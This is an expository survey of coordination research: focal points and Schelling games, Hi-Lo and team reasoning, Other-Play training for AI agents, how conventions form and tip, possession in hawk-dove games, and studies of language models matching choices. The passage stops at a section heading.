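A third option can sometimes help players coordinate when they disagree over the first two. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a game from an experiment by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden in which players had to match on one of three options and none of the labels stood out. The first option paid 10 to one player and 9 to the other, the second paid 9 and 10, and the third paid 9 to each. Most players (69%) chose the third. They gave up at most 1 by doing so, and they no longer had to guess which of them should get more.

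In the other game the third option paid 9 and 8. It was still the only option of its kind, so players could have chosen it to be sure of matching, but only 5.6% did. Evidently an option needs more than uniqueness to become a focal point, and people may find it hard to settle on one that is worse for both of them than another available option.

Most of these games required the players to name the same thing, but in real bargaining people usually claim different things, as when two neighbours divide a field. In 2013 Isoni and his colleagues designed a game to capture this, and they used a version of it in the 2017 paper. Two players see a table on a screen, with a square at each end marking each player's base. Between the squares are two discs with money values, and each player privately claims one disc, both or neither. If no disc has two claimants, the players keep what they claimed. If they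 both claim the same disc, neither gets anything.

In some games, each base had a different disc closer to it. A disc's position didn't affect its value, but each player could expect the other to claim the disc closer to their own base. Suppose one disc is worth £11 to whoever takes it and the other £10. If each player takes the disc closer to their own base, one gets £1 less than the other, but both get far more than if they both claimed the £11 disc. In other games, both discs lay equally far from both bases, so their positions gave little guidance.

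In the 2013 experiment, players coordinated significantly more often when the discs' positions linked each player to an object, even when their interests conflicted. This result supports Schelling more than the X and Y game does. Players seem to accept a worse share more easily if they can see a connection between each person and what that person gets. But with the same spatial cue, they still coordinated less often when their interests conflicted than when they did not.

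Other cues in such games link a role or person to the better outcome, and they needn't be fair. Isoni and colleagues mention experiments in which people used the players' gender to decide who should get more. In others, the player described in the instructions as moving first tended to benefit, even though the order made no strategic difference because the other player couldn't see that move. Focal points can therefore help everyone avoid the worst outcome while regularly giving one kind of player the better share.

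Laboratory games may make conflict unusually obvious, because participants see exactly what each outcome is worth to both sides, whereas people bargaining elsewhere often have only a rough idea. Isoni and colleagues expected focal points to work better when some of this information was hidden, so they compared three conditions. In the first, players knew all the disc values. In the second, each player knew only their own. In the third, players knew the two possible values but not which disc had which value for whom. In the last two, neither player could tell whether their interests conflicted or coincided.

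The results mostly did not support the hypothesis. Players who knew nothing about which disc was worth more benefited more from the spatial cue, but still coordinated less well than players who knew they had no conflict. Players who knew only their own values would have done best to ignore them, since the other player couldn't see them and so they couldn't help the two coordinate. These players failed to ignore them, and coordinated no better than players who knew that their interests conflicted.

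## Whether reasoning alone leads to the focal point

People often reach a focal point, but that doesn't show whether they do so by reasoning. If any sufficiently rational agent could work out which option to choose, advanced AI systems should be able to as well. But if people rely on habits and associations they happen to share, a different kind of mind might fail.

The game Hi-Lo isolates the problem. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if they choose differently. The players have no conflict of interest. Almost everyone who plays the game in experiments chooses High, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why a rational player should.

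Let *p* be the probability that the other player chooses High. High is then worth 2*p* on average and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is the better choice when

2*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/3.

A player who is sure that the other will choose Low should also choose Low, so both choosing Low is a Nash equilibrium. To choose High, a player needs a reason to think the other is more than one-third likely to choose it. But the other player is in the same position, so each can conclude only "I should choose High if you will".

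Caring about each other wouldn't help the players reason their way to the focal point in Hi-Lo. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, point out that the two players always receive the same amount as each other, so a player who valued only what the other receives would face the same payoffs as a selfish one.

### Gilbert's argument

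Gilbert (1989) argued in *Rationality and Salience* that even if an option such as High stands out, this gives a rational agent no reason to choose it. In her example, a kidnapper holds two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has a board with red, blue, yellow and purple buttons. If they press the same colour, they go free. Otherwise, they both die. They then hear on the radio that the president's birthday party will have red tablecloths, jackets and food, so red stands out for both of them, and both know this.

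Sally should press red if Joe will, and Joe will if he expects her to. She tries to work out what he expects, but he is asking the same question about her. She knows that they are both thinking of red, but not that either will press it. Gilbert also imagined a different broadcast, announcing that Sally and Joe are both phobic about red and would avoid it at any cost. Red would still stand out, but only because neither would choose it.

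The philosopher Jane Heal argued that choosing the salient option is rational because it is the only reliable way to coordinate. Gilbert replied that pressing blue would work just as well if both did it. She granted that if anything could help Sally and Joe, it would have to be salience, and that a population whose members all chose the salient option would do well. But this shows that the tendency is useful, not that reasoning would produce it. Gilbert took a similar view of precedent in *Rationality, coordination, and convention*: a past success doesn't by itself give rational agents a reason to repeat it.

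In practice, Sally would know something about how people behave, which Gilbert deliberately left out. Even a little of this knowledge would be enough to guide her choice. If she thinks Joe is 28% likely to press red and 24% likely to press each of the other colours, red is her best choice. So the argument seems right, but it implies that rational people need some evidence about each other beyond their rationality, not that they will fail to coordinate. Evidence about humans might not carry over to other minds.

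### Making High rational by definition

Harsanyi and Selten's payoff-dominance principle would settle Hi-Lo immediately, since it makes choosing the equilibrium that is best for everyone part of rationality. Harsanyi gave up the principle because of an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann about the stag hunt, where a hunter's announcement reveals little about what he will do. This objection doesn't apply to Hi-Lo, because a player who plans to choose Low wants the other to choose Low too, and so has no reason to announce "High".

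Gold and Colman's more basic complaint is that the principle assumes what it was supposed to explain. Harsanyi and Selten themselves regarded it as a temporary workaround.

A player might instead start from ignorance. If I have no idea what you will do, I could treat your two options as equally likely, which gives High an expected payoff of 1 and Low 0.5. But as Gold and Colman observe, if this argument were valid, you could follow it too and would be certain to choose High, so I would be wrong to give High a probability of one half. High would still be my better choice, but two players who know they both reason this way can't consistently hold the belief that led them to it.

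### Levels of reasoning

Theories of level-based reasoning, such as cognitive hierarchy theory, avoid the contradiction by dropping the assumption that players regard each other as equally thoughtful. They start from an imagined "level-0" player who picks without strategic thought, perhaps at random or by taking whatever comes to mind. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and higher-level players reply to those below them.

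In Hi-Lo, a level-0 player who picks at random chooses High half the time, which is above the threshold of one third. A level-1 player therefore chooses High, and so does every player at a higher level. Sally's problem has a similar solution if people who press a button without thinking are slightly more inclined to press red.

The main objection is that players then coordinate by making a mistake. Each believes that the other reasons less far, and they can't both be right. Gold and Colman find it strange that we should have to relax the assumption of rationality to explain such an obvious choice. Defenders can reply that they are describing how people think, and people often reason only a few steps ahead. That is fair for a theory of human behaviour, but it gives us little reason to expect agents who reason much further to coordinate in the same way.

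These theories also depend heavily on how level-0 players choose. When a game's payoffs don't distinguish the options, level-1 players have no reason to prefer any option if level-0 players choose at random. The explanation then depends entirely on what people pick when they aren't trying to match anyone.

### Choosing among descriptions

The economist Michael Bacharach studied the earlier stage in which players describe the options to themselves. He called the concepts a player uses to do this a frame. Sitzia and Zheng (2019), in *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points*, explain the idea with one of his examples. Two players each secretly mark one of 20 wooden blocks and win a prize if they mark the same one. Two blocks are red and 18 are yellow. One of the yellow blocks has a wavy grain, which is easy to miss.

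A player who notices only the colours has two options, to mark "a red block" or "a yellow block". If both players pick a red block at random, they match half the time, and if both pick a yellow one at random, they match one time in 18. A player who also notices the grain can mark "the wavy block", which guarantees a match if the other player notices the grain and marks that block too.

Suppose each player notices the grain with probability *q*, and anyone who misses it marks a red block at random. If players who notice the grain mark the wavy block, each of them matches with probability *q* by marking it and with probability (1 − *q*)/2 by marking a red block. The wavy block is therefore the better choice when *q* > 1/3. But if everyone who notices the grain marks a red block, a player who marks the wavy block never matches. Both patterns are equilibria when *q* > 1/3, although the pair does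 better with the wavy block only when *q* > 2/3.

Frames explain how one block among 20 can become a candidate and why a focal point that is too subtle may fail. But they turn the matching problem into something like Hi-Lo, in which one equilibrium is better than another and the players still need a reason to expect the better one. Bacharach addressed this by combining frames with a different account of how players reason.

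### Team reasoning

Bacharach and Robert Sugden each developed a theory of team reasoning, in which a person asks "what should we do?" and then does her own part, rather than asking "what should I do, given what the other does?" In Hi-Lo, High and High is the best combination for the pair, so two team reasoners who know that they both reason this way choose High. Bacharach (2006), in *The Hi-Lo Paradox, from Beyond Individual Choice*, argued that findings in social psychology and evolutionary biology are consistent with people tending to reason as a team.

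This differs from ordinary altruism because, as we saw, no amount of concern for the other player changes the payoffs in Hi-Lo. Most advocates of team reasoning hold that changed payoffs can't credibly account for its recommendations, a view that *Cooperation fairness and team reasoning* calls the "incompatibility claim".

Team reasoning also applies to games other than Hi-Lo. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and a lone defector gets 5, mutual cooperation gives the pair the highest total, 6. A team reasoner who adds up the payoffs would therefore cooperate, even though defecting is better for her individually.

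Bacharach treated whether people think as members of a team as a matter of psychology, since some see a situation in terms of "we" and others don't. Gold and Colman think that attempts to prove it rational to identify with a group face problems that probably can't be solved, and they suggest looking for a moral justification instead. A moral justification would not persuade an agent that gives no weight to other parties' interests.

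The difficulty becomes practical when a player isn't sure the other is a team reasoner, a case Bacharach also studied. Take the earlier stag hunt, in which hunting stag pays 4 if both do it and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare pays 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare. Suppose each hunter has a 50% chance of being a team reasoner, and everyone else hunts hare. If all team reasoners hunt stag, the average payoff is 2.25, compared with 2 if everyone hunts hare, so the policy is good for the group. But the team reasoners still average only 2, while the others average 2.5, and any one team reasoner could also get 2.5 by switching to hare.

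Even where team reasoning works, the players have to decide who belongs to the team. The two strong players who share C's goods could ask "what should we do?" without including C in "we".

### Pick, guess and coordinate

All of these accounts predict High in Hi-Lo, so the game can't show which one describes people best. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested level-based reasoning against team reasoning in two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. Participants saw lists of possible answers under three instructions: simply choose an answer ("pick"), guess what another participant would choose ("guess"), or match a partner who was also trying to match them ("coordinate").

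The two theories can predict different choices from a list of three popular seaside resorts and one dull inland town. Most people asked simply to pick a place will name a resort, and most people asked to guess someone else's pick will expect that. On the level-based account, coordinators start from what others would pick, so they should also name the most popular resort. Team reasoners look for a rule that would work if both people followed it. If the three resorts are about equally popular, team reasoners would do better to name the town, because it is the only one of its kind.

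One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Amsterdam was the one that favoured team reasoning. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, who later gave the same questions to language models, also had GPT-5.2 sort the human answers by what made them stand out. In Amsterdam, people who were coordinating moved towards answers that stood out as exceptions, and away from the extreme options that people favoured when picking or guessing. In Nottingham, people made little use of exceptions. (There were only 14 questions in each set, and a language model's sorting is at best a rough guide.)

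People may therefore switch methods depending on the question. If one answer is an obvious favourite, choosing it works well enough, so they don't need to search for the odd one out.

*Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) considers another rival to team reasoning, in which players choose the best reply to a partner who picks at random. Such players also choose High in Hi-Lo, but the two accounts predict different choices in the stag hunt above. Hare is the better reply to a random partner, whereas a team reasoner confident in their partner would hunt stag. So when people do well in Hi-Lo, we can't assume that they would also reach the better outcome when a failed attempt leaves them worse off than the safe choice.

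### Agents that can't rely on labels

Designers of artificial agents face the same problem when their agents must work with strangers. They often train an agent by self-play, in which it plays a game repeatedly with a copy of itself and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The two copies can settle on any convention that works for them, and an agent from a separate training run may settle on a different one. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

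They illustrate it with a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers and are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. The levers have no labels, so nothing distinguishes the nine from each other. Two players who each pull one of the nine at random match with probability 1/9 and get about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because it is the only one with its payoff, so both players can pick it out and get 0.9 for certain.

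The Other-Play method finds this lever by scrambling whatever the game leaves interchangeable. Let *J*(π₁, π₂) be the average payoff when the players follow plans π₁ and π₂, and let φ be a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as a swap between two of the nine levers. Self-play looks for the plans that maximise *J*(π₁, π₂), whereas Other-Play maximises

the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all such relabellings.

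A plan to pull a particular 1-point lever does badly by this measure, because relabelling can switch the partner's choice to any of the nine. A plan to pull the 0.9-point lever is unaffected, because no relabelling moves that lever. When Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game, self-play agents earned 1 point with their training partners but failed with agents from other training runs. Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with both.

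Level-based reasoning does worse here than in Hi-Lo. A random level-0 player pulls each lever a tenth of the time, so level 1 expects 0.1 points from a 1-point lever and 0.09 from the odd one, and chooses among the nine 1-point levers. Higher levels do the same. A little salience would fix this, because level 1 would pull the odd lever if level 0 were more than about 11% likely to pull it, instead of 10%.

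Hu and colleagues proved that if your partner's designer uses Other-Play and neither of you can rely on labels, you can't do better than to use it too. But the designers then face Gilbert's circle themselves, because each needs some reason to expect the others to use Other-Play. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever gets nothing with partners trained by self-play, which always pull one of the other nine. Hu and colleagues framed their problem as finding the learning rule that independent designers should agree on.

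They also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. The next table shows average scores for agents paired with their training partner and with separately trained agents of the same type. The "card prediction" agents were also trained to predict whether a card was playable.

| | Training partner | Separately trained agents |
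|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Self-play with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Self-play with card prediction** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **Both additions** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The plain self-play agents played very well with familiar partners but very poorly with unfamiliar ones. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read it as "play your second card". Other-Play scrambled the colours during training so that agents could not rely on conventions about particular colours. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, so a shared grounding in the facts of the game also seems to matter.

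Twenty people from a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, and Hu and colleagues called the results preliminary, but they suggest that removing arbitrary conventions can help agents work with people too.

*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) describes how to build the symmetries into an agent's neural network, which also leads the agent to choose the 0.9 lever. With either method, someone first has to know which features are interchangeable. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which applies Other-Play to a cooperative cooking game, notes that the game's symmetries depend on the layout of each kitchen, so no single list of them covers the whole game.

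Even a complete list of a game's symmetries can leave several plans tied. Suppose two players each pull one of two identical levers, see what the other pulled, and then pull again. If they happen to match the first time, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Relabelling the levers doesn't turn one plan into the other, and both plans work equally well when the labels are scrambled. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they pull different levers. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) proves that Other-Play falls short in a two-stage lever game unless it settles on a single class of equivalent plans, and adds a tie-breaking rule to choose one.

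### What structure can settle

Reasoning can thus find an option that the structure of a game makes unique, provided both players look for one. People can sometimes do this too. Sitzia and Zheng describe a game by Blume and Gneezy in which players must choose the same sector of a disc with two black sectors and three white ones. One white sector lies between the two black ones. Players can identify only this sector without labels, because turning the disc over swaps the two black sectors and also swaps the other two white ones. People found this sector hard to spot, but still matched more often than they would have by chance. In Sitzia and Zheng's own experiment, pairs of people deciding together did better at this game than individuals. People who found the special sector also coordinated better in other games, as long as any conflict of interest was small. Finding a focal point therefore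 seems more like solving a puzzle than Schelling supposed.

Many of Schelling's questions have no such solution. An agent that can't tell left from right or top from bottom could sort the squares of his four-by-four grid into only three kinds: four corners, eight other squares on the edge and four in the middle. Two such agents could match at most a quarter of the time. Most of Schelling's respondents ticked the upper left corner, perhaps because they read from left to right and top to bottom, so they matched more often. In a three-by-three grid, the agents could always match by choosing the centre. Players choosing between heads and tails, or between the left and right sides of a road, have no unique option unless they share some association or precedent.

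Experimenters who want to study coordination without labels therefore have to remove them deliberately. Language-model agents need numbered levers to state their choice, but "lever 1" is an obvious focal point. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives each agent its own scrambled numbering to avoid this.

Schelling's task of writing the same positive number raises a further problem because too many of the options are unique. If the order of the numbers is part of the game, no two are interchangeable. The number 1 is the smallest, 2 is the only even prime, and every other number has some description that fits it alone. Always writing 7 would work as well as always writing 1 if both players did it. Schelling's respondents favoured 1, presumably because "the smallest" is one of the first descriptions people think of. Even agents with unlimited reasoning ability would need some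 evidence about which description the other would try first, such as similar training or access to each other's code.

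## How conventions form, and why possession is often respected

People seldom face a coordination problem for the first time. A driver on a narrow road has watched other drivers keep right for years, and she can predict what the next driver will do better from that experience than from any reasoning about his rationality.

The philosopher David Lewis built his account of convention, published in 1969, on recurring problems of this kind. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis first defined a convention as a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation that meets five conditions:

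1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as at least all but one do.
5. There is another regularity, incompatible with this one, that everyone would prefer everyone to follow if at least all but one did.

All this must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.

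Driving on the right easily fits Lewis's definition, but the fourth condition excludes some equilibria. In the earlier stag hunt, a hunter who goes after hares gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if the other also hunts hare. He would rather the other hunted stag, so hunting hare is not a convention in Lewis's sense, even though it is a Nash equilibrium when both do it. The philosopher Tyler Burge challenged the fifth condition by imagining an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Their language still seems conventional, although they know of no alternative. Both cases are conventions in the looser sense of a pattern that each person follows because the others are expected to, where another pattern could have served.

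### Precedent

Lewis used Schelling's idea of salience to explain how people arrive at a convention. Suppose a phone call drops. If both people ring back they get a busy signal, and if both wait they never talk, so each wants to do the opposite of the other. If the original caller rang back last time, that solution now stands out and each can expect the other to remember it, with every success strengthening the precedent.

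Precedents can be ambiguous, though. Perhaps the original caller was also the older of the two. If the younger one makes the next call, "the original caller rings back" and "the older one rings back" refer to different people. They will coordinate only if both think first of the same description of the last occasion, as in the example of two people writing down a number. Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, argues that inferences from past to future can rest on salience alone. If so, a shared history helps people coordinate only if they notice the same things in it.

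Even so, people who have dealt with each other for years have the kind of evidence that Gilbert's two prisoners lacked.

### Order without goodwill or police

Sugden credits David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) with many of the key ideas in the modern theory. Hume gave the example of two men in a rowing boat that goes nowhere unless they keep time. They fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything or needing to like each other. Hume explained property similarly. Each person leaves others in possession of what they have because he expects them to do the same for him, and he is better off than he would be in a free-for-all. Such conventions can form without a central authority, as when inmates of prisoner-of-war camps settled on a single form of money, such as cigarettes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

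A driver on the wrong side of the road risks a crash whether or not the police are watching. Lewis thought that conventions also tend to become norms, because breaking one goes against what others expect and prefer, and they may reproach or distrust the person who does it. Gilbert accepted that this tends to happen but pointed out that rational agents could follow a convention without regarding it as a norm or punishing anyone.

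Theft is a harder case than bad driving, because a thief who meets no resistance gains. A convention of property therefore needs something that leaves thieves worse off for stealing.

### Mistakes and the long run

Precedent helps explain why a convention lasts, but not why some conventions are more common than others. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young, in a paper from the same year, offered an explanation using the models mentioned earlier, where players usually choose the best reply but occasionally make mistakes. In Young's version, adaptive play, each player sees only part of what others did in the past, and players need no common knowledge and only a little rationality.

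In a simplified example, ten hunters play the stag hunt from before, in which stag is the better choice if more than two-thirds of the others hunt it. Each day, every hunter chooses the best reply to the previous day's shares of stag and hare, but has a 5% chance of doing the opposite by mistake. If all ten mean to hunt stag, three mistakes make no difference, because 70% still hunt stag. Four mistakes lower the share to 60%, so the next day everyone means to hunt hare. If all ten mean to hunt hare, seven must make a mistake on the same day for the group to switch to stag. In a large population, just over a third must make a mistake at once for the group to switch from stag to hare, and just over two-thirds for it to switch from hare to stag.

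The chance of at least four mistakes on a given day is about 1 in 970, while the chance of at least seven is about 1 in 12 million. So the hunters abandon stag after about three years on average, but abandon hare only after about 33,000 years. In the long run, they hunt hare on more than 99.9% of days, and this share approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer. Economists call an outcome stochastically stable if its share of the time stays above zero in this limit. In a game like this one, the stochastically stable outcome is the risk-dominant one, because the action that does better when others are equally likely to choose either action also takes more mistakes to displace.

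The long run can be very long, however. A group of 100 hunters stops hunting stag only if at least 34 of them make a mistake on the same day. At one hunt a day, the average wait for that is over a million times the age of the universe. A large population that starts out hunting stag could therefore, in practice, keep doing so indefinitely.

The wait is much shorter if people deal mainly with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle and each responds only to the two beside him. If two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake, each now has one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare. Half is below the two-thirds threshold, so they stay with hare. The hunters on either side of them switch for the same reason, and hare spreads around the circle. A small cluster of stag hunters couldn't spread like this, because a hunter with one neighbour of each kind prefers hare.

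The conclusion that hare wins also depends on mistakes being equally common in both states, which is doubtful. Hunters living on hares might experiment more than hunters who are eating well. If the ten hunters err 10% of the time when they mean to hunt hare and 1% of the time when they mean to hunt stag, a group hunting hare is more than four times as likely to switch to stag on any given day as a group hunting stag is to switch to hare. The group therefore spends about 82% of its time on stag. The payoff-dominant outcome can also win if players imitate whoever is doing well or can move to a group with a better convention.

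### How many people it takes to change a convention

In these models a convention changes by accident, but people sometimes try to change one deliberately. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many people that takes. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs within a group saw a picture of a face, and each person gave it a name. Both earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew the size of the group or had any incentive to get the whole group to agree, but every group soon settled on one name.

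The experimenters then added confederates who pushed a different name. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the population, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other participants adopted the new name. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the new name caught on only in the group with the extra confederate.

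In Centola and colleagues' model, a quarter can be enough because people have limited memory. A person should use the new name only if more than half of her partners will. Suppose everyone judges this by what their last 12 partners did. If 25% of the population uses the new name, about 1.4% of people will by chance have met it more than six times out of 12, and they will switch. At 15%, only about 0.07% will. Each switch makes the new name a little more common, so with enough confederates, more and more people switch. With too few, those who switched meet the old name again and go back to it, as they did in the experiment.

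The minority needed to change a convention is larger when people remember more interactions, though in the model it stays well below half even when they remember more than 100. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) also found in simulations that the threshold grows with memory, and that a minority above it can fail if it doesn't have enough time.

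The 25% threshold is not universal, as Centola and colleagues emphasised. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports earlier estimates ranging from 3.5% to 40%, while *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the typical threshold at 20–30%. The threshold can also depend on the convention. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), it took a larger minority to make groups of language models give up a name they were inclined to favour.

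Change was relatively easy in the naming experiment because one name for a face was as good as another and the group had used the old one only briefly. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied groups whose preferences gradually shifted, so that members had to weigh the benefit of leaving the old norm against the penalty for not conforming. For 96% of the groups, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. People can therefore keep a bad convention in place by punishing those who would otherwise be the first to abandon it.

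### Fight if you hold it, yield if you do not

Property involves more conflict than names do, because two people who want the same object can't both have it. Biologists study such conflicts with the hawk-dove game. Suppose two equally strong animals meet over a prize worth 4. A hawk fights for it, while a dove yields to a hawk and shares equally with another dove. In a fight, the winner gains 4 and the loser's injury counts as −10, so two hawks average (4 − 10)/2 = −3 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets nothing.

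If nothing distinguishes the two animals, the population settles where animals act as hawks 40% of the time. Hawks and doves then both average 1.2 per meeting, and 16% of meetings end in a fight.

Now suppose one of the two already holds the prize. They could follow the rule "fight if you hold it, yield if you do not", which biologists call the bourgeois strategy. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* makes the standard assumption that each animal is the owner half the time. When both animals follow the rule, each gets 4 as the owner and 0 as the intruder, an average of 2. A hawk facing an animal that follows the rule averages only 0.5, because it gets 4 as the owner but −3 as the intruder. A dove averages 1. It gets 2 as the owner, because the intruder also yields and they share the prize, and 0 as the intruder.

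So once the others follow the rule, the best reply is to follow it too, and there are no fights. But the reverse rule, "yield if you hold it, fight if you do not", works just as well. The table shows the average payoff of each plan against each rule.

| | Other lets the owner keep it | Other lets the intruder take it |
|---|---|---|
| **Let the owner keep it** | 2 | −0.5 |
| **Let the intruder take it** | −0.5 | 2 |
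| **Always hawk** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Always dove** | 1 | 1 |

An animal that follows one rule against a partner that follows the other fights half the time and shares half the time, for an average payoff of −0.5. Each rule is therefore stable once it is established. Occasional mistakes don't favour either rule, because each does better than the other when more than half of the population follows it, so it takes equally many mistakes to displace either. Stability can explain why animals or people would settle such conflicts by possession, but not why the rule favours the owner.

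Sugden treats respect for possession as a convention, although it fails Lewis's fourth condition, that anyone who conforms wants everyone else to conform too. Someone who follows the owner-keeps rule averages 2 if others also follow it, but would average 3 if they all played dove. Even someone who is always the intruder does better by following the rule, because he averages 0 by respecting possession and −3 by fighting owners who fight back.

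Respect for possession depends on the two sides being fairly evenly matched. An intruder who wins a fight with probability *w* gets 4*w* − 10(1 − *w*) on average by fighting, which is positive when *w* is above 5/7, or about 71%. An intruder this strong has no selfish reason to respect the rule, even if the owner is sure to fight. The balance of strength also matters for property between humans and AIs.

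The owner's threat to fight must also be credible. In the hawk-dove game both sides choose at once, but a thief usually moves first, and fighting to recover what was taken may only leave the owner worse off. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) models this problem with a passer-by who can take an owner's goods, and who can first accept a slightly lower payoff to learn something about the owner's past behaviour. When passers-by could learn only how the owner last reacted to a theft, respect for property often developed. Owners who fought back gained a tough reputation, and kept it because informed passers-by left them alone.

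When passers-by could learn exactly how often an owner fought, they stopped respecting possession. Owners all came to fight just often enough to deter theft, so checking an owner's record was no longer worthwhile. Once passers-by stopped checking, owners had no reason to maintain a reputation for fighting.

### Do animals and people respect possession itself?

Under the reverse rule, whoever took the prize would become its owner and have to give it up to the next arrival, so nobody could keep a nest or a tool long enough to use it. The simple game leaves out this problem because it gives the winner the full value at once. People and animals may also respect possession because it is the more obvious cue, or because owners tend to be stronger or more determined. If strength is the reason, animals that appear to respect possession may just be avoiding fights they would lose.

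*Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) reports that later studies did not confirm the result of an early field experiment in which possession alone seemed to decide contests between male speckled wood butterflies. The males wait for females in pools of sunlight on the forest floor. In the early experiment, the experimenter netted the male that held a pool and released him once another male had moved in, and the new owner won every time. In later field studies, previous owners typically recaptured their territory after a contest in the air. In a large outdoor cage, males persisted longer, and so were more likely to win, if they had recently met females near the territory.

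*Mice in social conflict show rule-observance behavior enhancing long-term benefit* lists butterflies, damselflies and social spiders as animals that retreat from a resident regardless of its fighting ability. Leimar and McNamara's review makes the butterfly example doubtful. They conclude that owners tend to win across species, but mainly because owners fight better or value winning more.

These explanations are hard to separate because owners and intruders often differ physically. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior*, a review of contests between butterflies, reports that owners are larger than intruders in some species, smaller in at least one, and about the same size in others. In *Contests over reproductive resources in female roller beetles*, owners of a food ball won 110 of 242 contests, lost 65 and shared the ball in 67. Owners had a clear advantage, but the result also depended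 on the beetles' relative size and on whether they had bred before. In many animals, unlike in the game, possession seems to be only one of the things that decide a contest.

For people, the game with the two discs offers some indirect support. Players coordinated better when each had a disc closer to their own base, but nobody held either disc beforehand.

Human ownership also goes well beyond possession. *The continuing evolution of ownership* contrasts the possessiveness of animals with the way people transfer things to one another, and argues that models centred on territory tend to neglect this difference. A bicycle still belongs to its owner when she lends it to a friend or leaves it outside a shop. To respect her claim, others have to rely on the bicycle's history and on shared rules about which parts of that history establish ownership.

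## Language models matching choices without communication

Gilbert's two prisoners were stuck because neither had any evidence about what the other would do. Language models have more evidence because they learn to predict text from a large amount of human writing. Different models learn from much of the same text, so they may share many of the associations that led Schelling's respondents to choose heads. Two copies of one model share all their training. How much models share with people is less clear, because people also draw on their surroundings and daily lives.

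### The same questions for people and models

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the 28 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The three instructions (choose freely, guess or match) stayed the same, but the partner was now another language model. Models often favour the first item in a list, so the researchers shuffled each list into three orders and ran the question 30 times in each order, for 90 runs in all.

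Multiplying the coordination index by the number of options makes scores comparable across questions with different numbers of options. Random answers then score about 1 on any question, and complete agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The table shows average scores for people and for two model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, when both partners come from the same family.

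| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, choosing freely** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, trying to match** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, choosing freely** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, trying to match** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When choosing freely, people agreed only slightly more often than chance, while the models agreed about twice as often as chance. When trying to match, the Llama models did better than people in both cities, and the Qwen models did about as well as people.

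The models did worse when different families were mixed, as the Hanabi agents did with unfamiliar partners. In their main comparison, Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, the last of which OpenAI released for anyone to run. The pool kept up with people in Amsterdam but did clearly worse than people in Nottingham. Aharon and colleagues write that people in Nottingham also did better than models from a single family, but their own averages for Llama, in the table above, suggest otherwise.

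The researchers also tested three newer closed models, GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but left them out of the main comparison, which covers only models that show their full reasoning.

### Saturday night, Florida and money

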